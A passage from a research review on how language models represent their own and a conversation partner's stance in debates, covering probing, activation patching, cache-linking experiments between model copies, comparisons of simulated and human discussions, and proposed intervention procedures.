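Steele and colleagues, whose sentences contrast what Anna believes with what is real, also found a difference between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the color word perfectly distinguished whether the color belonged to Anna's belief or to reality, even though the part of the vector that controls the answer does not encode this distinction.

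The researchers tested the separate component that selects between belief and reality by copying it from a sentence about another object in another color into the last token of the original question. The answer switched between the original object's believed and real colors every time, and never became the other object's color. Removing the component from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size changed almost nothing. A researcher who patched only the color word would have concluded that the model does not separate belief from reality.

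### What would have to hold in a debate

Unlike in these stories, each speaker in a debate appears many times, a stance fills whole paragraphs, and one speaker is the character the model itself is playing.

Order of appearance may be a poor label in a long text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) gave nine models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and asked who loved what. With 20 pairs in the list, position determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle. Models compensated by also using the name in the question or a direct pointer to the answer. In a 20-turn debate, a model might therefore fail to find a stance by its position, such as "the ninth message", but still find it through the speaker's name or role.

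In ordinary conversations, models do seem to look up earlier information when they need it. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models on dialogues in which a user searches for something, such as a hotel, and states requirements along the way. A probe identified a requirement with 96% to 99% accuracy at the words where the user stated it, but with only 18% to 31% accuracy three turns later, just before the model acted. When the researchers wrote out the name of the field to fill in, such as the price range, the probe identified the value at that point with 62% to 94% accuracy.

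The models also used the earlier words. Blocking attention to them reduced the share of correct values from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking attention to other passages of the same length changed it by less than one percentage point.

Dokme and Heck found that when a user changed a requirement, the old value remained readable where the user had first stated it and continued to influence the model. They compared dialogues with the same words in the same place, where only a later cue showed whether the old value still applied. Replacing the value cut the influence of those words by more than half but did not eliminate it. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference. If stances work the same way, a debate partner's old stance could stay active in an agent after the partner changes sides, and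 the agent might go on rebutting it. But only one party in these dialogues has requirements, so they cannot show whether a model keeps track of who holds a view.

A crossed design lets researchers repeat the "beer" experiment with stances. In the original dialogue, the agent supports free tuition and its partner opposes it. The question is about the partner's stance, so the answer is "oppose". In the donor dialogue, the stances are reversed and the question is about the agent's own stance, so the answer is again "oppose". The researcher copies the vector at the last token of the question from the donor run into the original run. If the vector carries the word "oppose", the answer stays the same. If it carries a pointer to the agent, the model retrieves the agent's stance from the original dialogue and answers "support".

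For the mechanism to explain debates, the pointer would have to work after ten turns as well as after two, and with the chat slots swapped. Even when nobody asks a question, redirecting the pointer just before the agent's reply should make the agent respond as if the other speaker's stance were the one to answer. Redirecting it should make no difference in an agreeing pair, where both speakers hold the same stance.

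### Linking two copies of a model

Xu's experiment, in which linked copies of a model had to choose a delivery service, allows a direct test of which copy a representation belongs to. One copy, the receiver, reads its partner's key-value cache as well as its own. The cache holds a key and a value for each token. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the content they can take from it.

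In one example, the partner's private card assigned it the priority of fastest delivery, and the receiver's card assigned it the most reliable delivery. Both cards also listed lowest emissions as the priority of Robin, the bystander. Only the partner's card included a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. If the receiver reports the surcharge, it has received the partner's information. If it also says that its own card assigned it the fastest delivery, it has mistaken the partner's priority for its own, which Xu calls misclaiming.

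Let o_own be what an attention head would read from the receiver's cache alone, and o_par what it would read from the partner's alone. The linked head reads a mixture:

o = o_own + β(o_par − o_own), where β = w·Z_par / (Z_own + w·Z_par).

Z_own and Z_par are the total attention weights on each cache before normalization, and w sets how much the partner's cache counts. For example, if Z_own is 3 and Z_par is 2, β is 2/5 = 0.40 at equal weight (w = 1) and 4/7 ≈ 0.57 at double weight (w = 2). The formula has no term for ownership, so a head draws more from whichever cache better matches its query.

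Keys record the position of each token. In one arrangement, the partner's cache kept its original positions, so the positions of the two cards overlapped. In the other, Xu moved the partner's cache to the positions just before the receiver's first token, without changing its content. In separate episodes, Xu replaced the link with a short text message from the partner, placed after the receiver's card. The table shows how often the receiver gave the partner's priority as its own assignment.

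| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0% | 0% |
| Overlapping cache, equal weight | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Moved cache, equal weight | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Overlapping cache, double weight | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Moved cache, double weight | 36.3% | 72.4% |
| Text message signed by the partner | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |

The receiver gave the partner's surcharge in every linked answer, wherever the cache was. The rates near 50% are what a receiver that ignored ownership would produce, because each priority belonged to the receiver in as many episodes as to the partner. Describing the holder of the partner's card in the third person, by name, hardly helped. Qwen still misclaimed the priority in 47.8% of answers, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary card in the same episodes.

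The receiver could also be confused about its own past choice. In one episode, Qwen chose Plan Oak for its reliability before the link opened. Once linked at double weight, it wrote that it had chosen Plan Sage for its speed and gave the partner's code word as its own.

Moving the cache had a large effect on Llama's answers about which priority it was using now. It named the partner's priority in 49.5% of answers before the move and 5.8% after it, but still gave the partner's priority as its original assignment in 43.4%. A debater could similarly report one stance when asked what it was told to argue and another when asked what it is arguing, so researchers should ask both questions.

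### Why fewer errors did not mean better attribution

After the move, Qwen's misclaiming dropped, but the receiver became worse at naming the partner's priority when asked about the partner. If the move had restored the receiver's ability to tell whose priority is whose, it should have become better at this, so the drop probably has another explanation.

| Answers at equal weight | Qwen, before and after the move | Llama, before and after the move |
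|---|---|---|
| Partner's priority correctly attributed to the partner | 17.3% → 12.8% | 41.0% → 31.5% |
| Robin's priority attributed to the partner | 57.8% → 74.4% | 14.6% → 35.9% |
| Own and partner's priorities both correct | 4.7% → 11.3% | 11.9% → 11.1% |

Moving the cache made the partner's priority less likely to appear in answers about either copy. When asked about the partner, the receiver more often gave Robin's priority, which both cards stated and which was its usual guess without a link. Even without a link, Llama got both priorities right in 12.6% of episodes by guessing the partner's. Only Qwen at double weight improved substantially, getting both right in 21.3% of episodes, up from 0.6%.

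The receiver could not reliably report the confusion either. Qwen was asked whether another participant's memory had entered its own. It answered yes 96.1% of the time when linked to its partner at double weight, and 93.9% of the time when the linked cache was only a copy of its own.

A study of debates could make the same mistake if it counted only how often an agent attributes its partner's stance to itself. An intervention that made the agent ignore its partner would lower that number. To show that attribution improved, the study must also check that the agent names its partner's stance correctly.

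### From a linked cache to a conversation

Unlike an ordinary conversation, a cache link gives the receiver access to the partner's private card and everything the partner computed from it, with no separate turn to mark where the partner's material begins. The 49% rate therefore can't be used to predict the rate in debates.

The text messages are a closer comparison. When the partner signed its message, the receiver correctly attributed the message's priority to the partner in 95.2% of answers in Qwen and 86.6% in Llama. This suggests that a model can usually keep two assigned views apart when each message is signed. However, Xu tested a single short message, multiple-choice answers and two fairly small models, so the results don't show what happens after many turns of argument.

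When messages had no signature, the receiver gave its partner's priority as its current one in 43% of answers in Qwen and 42% in Llama, but rarely as its original assignment. In a debate, such an agent would seem to have changed sides but could still report which side it started on. Researchers should therefore make the authorship of each message equally clear in every condition they compare.

The confusion over the cache arose mainly while the receiver was answering. In Qwen at double weight, closing the link just before the questions lowered misclaiming from 97.1% to 1.3%. In a debate, the partner's messages stay in the context, so the agent can reread them at every turn. Batra and colleagues blocked this rereading by masking attention, which shows that a message has influence but not whether the model attributes the view in it to the right speaker.

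Xu also steered Qwen with a vector for the partner's priority, scaled so that Qwen attributed that priority to the partner as strongly as it did with the link. Steering caused no misclaims, compared with 52.3% for the link in the same episodes. A vector can therefore convey a partner's view without making the model treat the view as its own, as a test of partner stance requires.

### A procedure for partner stance

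Li and colleagues provide a good template for such a test. After finding that some models mark their own messages internally, they edited that mark. At each layer, they chose the eight directions along which a model's own message differed most from the same text in the user slot. They then replaced the message's values along these directions with those from the user version.

Across seven combinations of model and mode, the edit reduced the rate at which the model claimed to have written the message to 7% or less. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message, though the strength of this effect varied widely. The fitted directions changed the rate by at least 17 percentage points, while random directions changed it by at most 15. Models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about arithmetic or the message's content.

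To test partner stance in the same way, a researcher needs debates in which own stance, partner stance and a bystander's stance vary independently. From one set of topics, the researcher estimates the direction u for own stance and v for partner stance. If v overlaps with u, changing it would also change own stance, so the researcher removes the part of v that lies along u and scales the rest to length 1, which gives v̂. The edit is then

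h′ = h + (a − h·v̂)·v̂,

where a is the average value of h·v̂, at the same kind of token, in dialogues where the partner has the desired stance. If a token has the value −1.5 and a is 2, the edit adds 3.5 along v̂ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Copying the value from a single paired dialogue would be a stricter form of patching. But a partner that changes sides also uses different words, so the tokens of the two dialogues would not line up.

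The researcher should try the edit at every layer and choose the layer by the edit's effect on the first set of topics, not by a probe's accuracy. The researcher should also test edits at the last token and at the partner's messages, first separately and then together. An edit at the last token alone leaves the messages unchanged, and the model can still look back at them. An edit to the messages alone may make them inconsistent with labels elsewhere. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* repeated its intervention at the last token of the prompt instead of the point where the model chooses its answer, which helps rule out the possibility that the edit merely favors a particular answer word.

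After each edit, the researcher asks in separate runs which side the agent itself is on, which side its partner is on and which side the bystander is on. For each question, the effect is the change in

log p("support") − log p("oppose").

The same measurements follow with an own-stance vector and with random vectors, all scaled to the same length. These invented numbers show a result that would be good evidence for a separate representation of partner stance:

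| Vector | Effect on own stance | Effect on partner stance | Effect on bystander's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner stance | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Own stance | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random (average size) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the partner-stance vector raised all three answers by about 3, it would probably just be making the word "support" more likely. If it raised the answers for the partner and the bystander but not for the agent, that would again suggest that it represents other people's views in general. Random vectors may be too weak a control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter control uses the difference in activations between two dialogues on different topics in which all three stances are the same.

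The vector could also represent agreement between the agent and its partner. To check, the researcher applies it to agents on both sides. If it represents "my partner supports this", it should make any agent more likely to answer "support" when asked about its partner's position. If it represents "my partner agrees with me", it should make "support" more likely for agents that support the policy and "oppose" more likely for agents that oppose it.

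Answers to direct questions do not show that the representation matters in the debate itself, so the agent should also write its next message under the edit. If the edit makes the agent represent an opposed partner as an ally, the agent should rebut the partner's arguments less and endorse them more, as rated by a judge that is not told which runs were edited. The agent's own position should stay the same, and a change in it would be evidence that the vector is not specific to the partner's stance. Most steering of simulated agents, by contrast, is meant to change the agent itself. For example, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) steered an agent's own attitude to risk to change its choices in a lottery.

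If the edit does not change the agent's answers, the researcher needs a positive control before drawing a conclusion, such as replacing the partner's messages with ones that argue the other side. If the new messages change the answers, the vector may not include the relevant directions, or the model may not use the stance at the edited tokens. If the new messages also have no effect, the questions do not measure the partner's stance.

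The experimenter should also decide in advance how small an effect counts as no effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an intervention that greatly changed which answer a model mentioned next in its reasoning. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. The researchers had not set a threshold beforehand, so they did not conclude that the final answer was insensitive to the edited state. The experimenter should run the whole test at both early and late turns, because Lampinen and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect can reverse over a conversation.

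## Judging whether results carry over to other conversations

Even a successful intervention shows only that one model used its partner's stance in one set of simulated debates. Other conversations may involve a new topic, a different model, a human partner, or speakers whose views nobody assigned. A result can hold under one of these changes but not another, so each needs its own evidence.

| Transfer to | Evidence needed |
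|---|---|
| New topics | The same probe or vector, unchanged, works on topics outside its training data, including topics of a different kind |
| Other models | The whole procedure, fixed in advance, gives the same result in several model families and sizes |
| Partners who are people | The probe works on activations recorded while the model talks with people whose stances the researcher has measured |
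| Conversations without assigned stances | The probe matches separate measurements of both speakers' views, in a sample with enough agreeing and disagreeing pairs |

Transfer to other models differs from the other kinds of transfer because a probe trained on one model cannot be used on another. A probe for a residual stream of 5,120 numbers does not fit one of 4,096, and even models of equal width use their dimensions differently. The finding can still transfer, for example that own stance and partner stance have separate directions. The sample size for the claim that a finding holds across models is the number of models tested, regardless of how many dialogues each one reads.

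### From generated persuasion to human conversations

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on generated dialogues and tested them on human ones. GPT-4o wrote about 100 training dialogues in which a persuader convinces a persuadee and about 100 in which the persuader fails. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, read these dialogues, and the researchers trained a linear probe on its residual stream at layer 26 to predict the outcome. Llama took no part in the conversations, so the probe concerns how a model represents two speakers it reads about rather than its own partner in a debate.

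The researchers used two test sets.

| | DailyPersuasion | PersuasionForGood |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | GPT-based agents | Pairs of people |
| Subject | Everyday choices, such as whether to volunteer | Donating to the charity Save the Children |
| Typical length | 10 turns | 20 turns |
| Dialogues tested | 186 (93 per outcome) | 401 (232 persuaded, 169 not) |
| Source of the label | GPT-4's judgment | Whether the persuadee decided to donate |
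| Where the signal peaks | The last one or two turns | The persuadee's turns 8, 10 and 12 |

The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by reading 50 of the dialogues themselves. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

After every turn, the probe scored the conversation up to that point. On the synthetic dialogues, it separated the two outcomes poorly until near the end, then perfectly at the second-to-last turn. On the human dialogues, its AUROC peaked around the middle and then fell. People usually said midway whether they would donate, then discussed practical details and said goodbye, whereas the synthetic persuadees stayed skeptical until the end and then decided. Asking Llama directly whether the persuadee was persuaded produced peaks at nearly the same turns, which suggests that the timing comes from the dialogues,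 not the probe.

The probe therefore partly carried over, since it was trained only on generated text and could still detect a human decision at the right moment. But its accuracy fell afterwards, even though the decision was still in the context. In one conversation, the persuadee refused at turn 16 ("I just can't see doing that") and again at turn 18, and the predicted probability of persuasion dropped sharply. It rose again at turns 19 and 20, when the two speakers wished each other a good day. Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the probe misclassifies a cheerful farewell as persuasion. This likely happens because a warm ending in a generated dialogue usually accompanies a "yes".

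A stance probe could make the same mistake when a tuition opposer thanks the supporter for a good discussion. A researcher can test for this by adding the same friendly goodbye to every debate and checking whether the readings change. Questions may also mislead a probe. In another conversation, the reading from a probe for the persuadee's agreeableness dropped sharply when the persuadee only asked for more information.

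Few of the original human conversations ended in refusal, so the researchers added unsuccessful ones written by GPT-4.1 to the human test set. The test therefore partly compares real donations with model-written refusals. Those refusals may be more explicit than real ones, which would raise the score, and they may come at different turns, which would shift the peak. Reporting results for the human-written dialogues alone would show whether the added ones had these effects.

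The human dialogues also differed from the training data in their writers, length and source of labels, and all 401 concerned one charity. If the probe had failed completely, nobody could have said which difference was responsible. Intermediate test sets, such as generated dialogues about the same charity or human debates with assigned sides, would help separate the effects of these differences. The researchers compared the probe with prompting but not with a word-count classifier. Deleting a single "No" or "Not" from a refusal strongly changed the probe's output, so vocabulary may account for much of its success.

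### Simulated groups agree too quickly

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared human discussions with simulated ones that started from the same opinions. The dataset covers 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four, discussing 107 topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), then chatted with each of the other three members in turn, writing a short public post before each chat. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again.

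The researchers then built an agent to play each person. Each agent received the person's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons and first post, and the four agents continued the discussion on their own. The researchers measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation of a group's four opinions. For example, if members at 1, 2, 5 and 6 each moved one point toward the middle, the standard deviation would fall by 0.94.

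| Average change in standard deviation | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

The public result is weak on its own, because the stated uncertainties (±0.17 for people and ±0.14 for Llama) are larger than the gap between the averages. The private gap is much wider, and Chuang and colleagues found differences in the same direction with other measures of spread.

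Too many of the agents also moved toward the middle, whereas people who started at an extreme often stayed there. Some agents moved past the middle to the other side. One participant, who distrusted mainstream news, gave a 1 to the statement that it does a good job and still called it biased in the last round. The agent playing this participant said it had changed its mind and ended at 6.

One possible cause is that the agents responded too strongly to their partners. People tended to move toward the stance of the first person they talked to, and the agents did so more consistently. Earlier work had shown that drift differs between models, but it had no human discussions for comparison, so it could not show how much drift is too much.

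Fine-tuning Llama to predict the messages that people actually wrote corrected much of this. The researchers tabulated how often opinions moved from each starting level to each final level, and measured the distance between the model's table and the human one. Fine-tuning reduced this distance from 0.79 to 0.26 for public posts and from 0.88 to 0.36 for private ratings. The agent playing the news skeptic now ended at 1. Fine-tuning also helped on 32 topics outside the training data and in two other small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-7B.

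Fine-tuning did not remove every difference between the agents and human groups. The agents' private ratings now converged slightly less than people's did, and the model still mispredicted how individuals changed their minds. Errors also remained larger when agents had to build on their own earlier messages than when they continued a human conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so researchers have to repeat any probing they did on the original model.

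Excess convergence, which *DEBATE* measured only in text, also matters for probes. Suppose two agents hold the same stance 80% of the time late in free simulated debates, while two people do so 55% of the time at the same stage. If a probe meant to detect the partner's stance actually detects the speaker's own, it would be 25 points less accurate on the human conversations. That drop could be mistaken for a difference in how models represent people.

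### When the partner is a person

A model also behaves differently when its partner is a person. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement, and the others debated an opinionated chatbot. The people's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's stance moved substantially toward theirs. Both sides shifted more when the chatbot had personal information about the person.

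An agent assigned to oppose free tuition may therefore change its stance when it talks to a person, so the researcher still has to measure that stance after each turn. People also bring in material that generated debates may lack, such as personal stories. Jiang and colleagues found that turns containing these stories were the most likely to coincide with a change of stance on either side. A probe trained on arguments about taxpayers and graduate earnings might respond quite differently to a parent describing a child's loan payments.

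Telling a model to write like a person is a poor substitute for recruiting people, though it is cheaper. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired people with human partners or with GPT-5 in a communication game. Telling GPT-5 to use short descriptions and analogies made the messages in human–AI pairs about as short as those between people. Participants still rated human partners better on every question in the exit survey. They judged 84% of human partners to be human, compared with 59% of the AI partners given these instructions and 12% of those without them.

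*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) offers a useful design for a study with people. It placed participants in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI agents with a supportive or contrarian stance. Across 1,572 judgments, participants could not tell AI teammates from human ones better than chance. A researcher could record an open model's activations in such groups as it reads messages from people and other agents in the same conversation, while the people treat both alike.

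### Does a model treat another model as a special partner?

If a model represents "another AI" differently from "a person", findings from model-to-model debates may not apply to conversations with users. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what they call interlocutor awareness, a model's ability to infer who it is talking to and adapt. They showed models single responses and asked which model family had written them. The test covered the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families.

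Models recognized their own family best, many with over 90% accuracy, but a model could achieve this by naming its own family every time. The F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 0.37 when GPT models identified GPT answers to math problems. Always answering "GPT" would score 0.33 if the five families were equally common. Accuracy also fell from 33.8% for systems released before a model's training data ended to 14.9% for later ones. So a studied model debating a newer one probably cannot identify its partner from a single message.

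Telling a model who its partner is can change what it writes. Choi and colleagues had one model explain math problems to another. When they told the explainer the solver's name instead of calling it "another agent", some weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10%, while strong solvers hardly benefited. In a second experiment, models wrote answers for a judge model. In most pairings, the judge preferred answers written by a model that knew the judge's name, but DeepSeek did worse when it knew DeepSeek was the judge. Both experiments measured only behavior and used samples of 100 items per dataset.

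*Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of undated slides by Metzgar from Princeton, examines the internals of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. Copies of the model talked in pairs for five turns. One copy's prompt described its partner as either a human with a name such as Gregory or an AI such as ChatGPT, but the partner was always another copy. Across 2,000 conversations, 17 of 23 measures of language and conversation quality differed depending on the label. The model asked more questions and used more filler words with a "human" partner, and was more polite with an "AI" partner. In a control where the prompt presented "a human" or "an AI" as a meaningless code word, none of the measures differed.

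A linear probe on the model's activations just before it replied identified the partner label with up to 79.5% accuracy, compared with at most 55.0% for the code word. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed 13 of 21 measures. This is good evidence that the label matters inside this model, but it is less clear what the direction represents. The model's earlier lines were already in its context, and their style differed between the labels, so the probe could have detected style. Steering toward "human" also added stage directions such as "giggle" to an answer about noisy neighbors, which suggests that the direction partly controls informality. However, Metzgar found that the direction aligned more closely with concepts such as emotions and attention than with unrelated controls.

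People responded to the labels differently from the model. Metzgar had 23 people talk to an AI labeled as either human or AI, and only four of the 23 measures differed between the labels. People rated conversations higher in quality when their partner was labeled human, while the model's conversations scored higher when its partner was labeled an AI. The number of differences is hard to compare because 2,000 conversations between models can reveal much smaller effects than a study of 23 people.

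Researchers studying stance can also vary the partner's label. They can replay the same tuition debate with the opposer introduced as a person, as an AI, or without any description. If the partner-stance direction is the same each time, the label does not affect it. To test whether the wording affects it, they can separately compare lines written by people with lines written by models. Testing only real people labelled "a human" would mix the two effects.

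### Conversations without assigned stances

If a researcher doesn't assign stances, they first have to find out what the speakers think. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) had two or three models form independent opinions on 50 survey questions before they replied to one another. It then tracked whether each model's position changed at individual turns and between the start and the end. A study of internals could do the same and use the initial opinions as labels.

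The drawback is that the researcher can no longer balance the stances by assigning them. Two copies of one model will often agree, and their disagreements will cluster on certain topics. The researcher would need to run many more conversations than the analysis requires, then select equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs within each topic. The selected conversations would be unusual, but the speakers would at least hold positions they had not been told to take.

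Existing human conversations avoid the problem of instructions, but they lack reliable labels. Using a language model to infer each speaker's stance is risky, as Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, which used 1,821 Reddit conversations about AI models. When a language model inferred a user's stance without seeing that user's last message, its answer matched the stance inferred from the full conversation 78% of the time. The researchers then revised only the message that another user had written just before the hidden one. Adding favorable arguments to that message moved the inferred stance by an average of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas a paraphrase moved it by only −0.04.

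The target user had written nothing new, so these shifts show that a label for one speaker can depend on what the other speaker said. They are not evidence of real opinion change, as the researchers emphasize. A partner-stance probe that matched such labels might only be reproducing the labeling model's mistake. Asking the speakers privately, as *DEBATE* did, gives much better labels.

### Small open models and closed strong ones

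Outside researchers can read activations only in models whose weights are available, which excludes the strongest models. Most have chosen small models. Jaipersaud and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters and acknowledge that they should test larger and different ones. Metzgar used a 13-billion-parameter model from an old generation. Prakash and colleagues, however, repeated false-belief experiments on a model with 405 billion parameters. Anthropic's researchers have examined the internals of the company's closed models, but outsiders cannot repeat that work.

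The evidence on interacting agents is particularly thin. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes the evidence on theory of mind in interacting agents as sparse and lists only behavioral work, with no interventions during the interaction and nothing on representations or mechanisms. The experiments on partner labels and on synchrony between agents' activations begin to fill this gap but do not cover assigned stances.

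Results from small models can understate or overstate an effect in larger ones. A small model may lack a representation that a larger one has, as the weak effects in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 suggest. It may also rely on a simple shortcut that a larger model no longer needs. Testing several sizes from one family shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale, but a trend over three or four sizes is weak evidence about a much stronger model.

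A researcher can still test a closed model's behavior. Suppose that steering an open model's partner-stance direction makes the model rebut its partner less, and that relabeling the partner as an ally has the same effect. The researcher can try the same relabeling on a closed model. If nothing changes, the finding probably does not carry over. If the closed model also rebuts less, the finding may carry over, but another mechanism could produce the same behavior. For better evidence, the developer would have to run the researcher's dialogues on the closed model, analyze its activations in the same way, and report the results, including failures.

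### What an artificial dialogue can prove

Synthetic dialogues can support some claims even though they are unlike ordinary talk. To show that a model *can* represent its partner's stance separately from its own, a researcher needs only one well-controlled setting in which it does so. A debate about free tuition with swapped roles, fixed wording and a crossed design is better for this than a thousand natural conversations, in which stance, style and topic vary together.

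Artificial settings can also rule out explanations. Telling a chatbot that its code word is "a human" showed that those words alone did not cause the differences Metzgar observed. Natural conversations could not have provided this comparison, because nobody would give a chatbot that instruction in one.

Contrived debates can also expose a faulty probe. Suppose a researcher writes 100 debates in which the opposer firmly refuses to change sides and then says a cheerful goodbye. A sound stance probe should still output "oppose" after the goodbye. A probe that switches to "support" is wrong about those debates, and the researcher should not trust it on real debates that end politely.

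This defense does not extend to claims about how often, how strongly or when something happens. Those quantities depend on the mix of conversations, which simulations can get badly wrong. In *DEBATE*, Llama's private opinions converged more than three times as much as people's, and in the persuasion study the decisive turn came at the end of generated dialogues but in the middle of human ones. A researcher who used simulations to estimate how quickly people are persuaded, or who monitored only the last two turns of a conversation, would be relying on features of the generated text.

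The setup can also create the representation that it reveals. Assigning the model a side and announcing an opponent may lead it to track two positions when it would not do so in a casual exchange about college costs. A positive result then shows an ability that the model might seldom use. A negative result may not carry over either, since a model that does not track a scripted opponent's position might still track that of a user who mentions their own debts. One artificial counterexample is enough to show that a probe is faulty, but no number of passed artificial tests shows that it will work on conversations containing something the researcher did not think to include.
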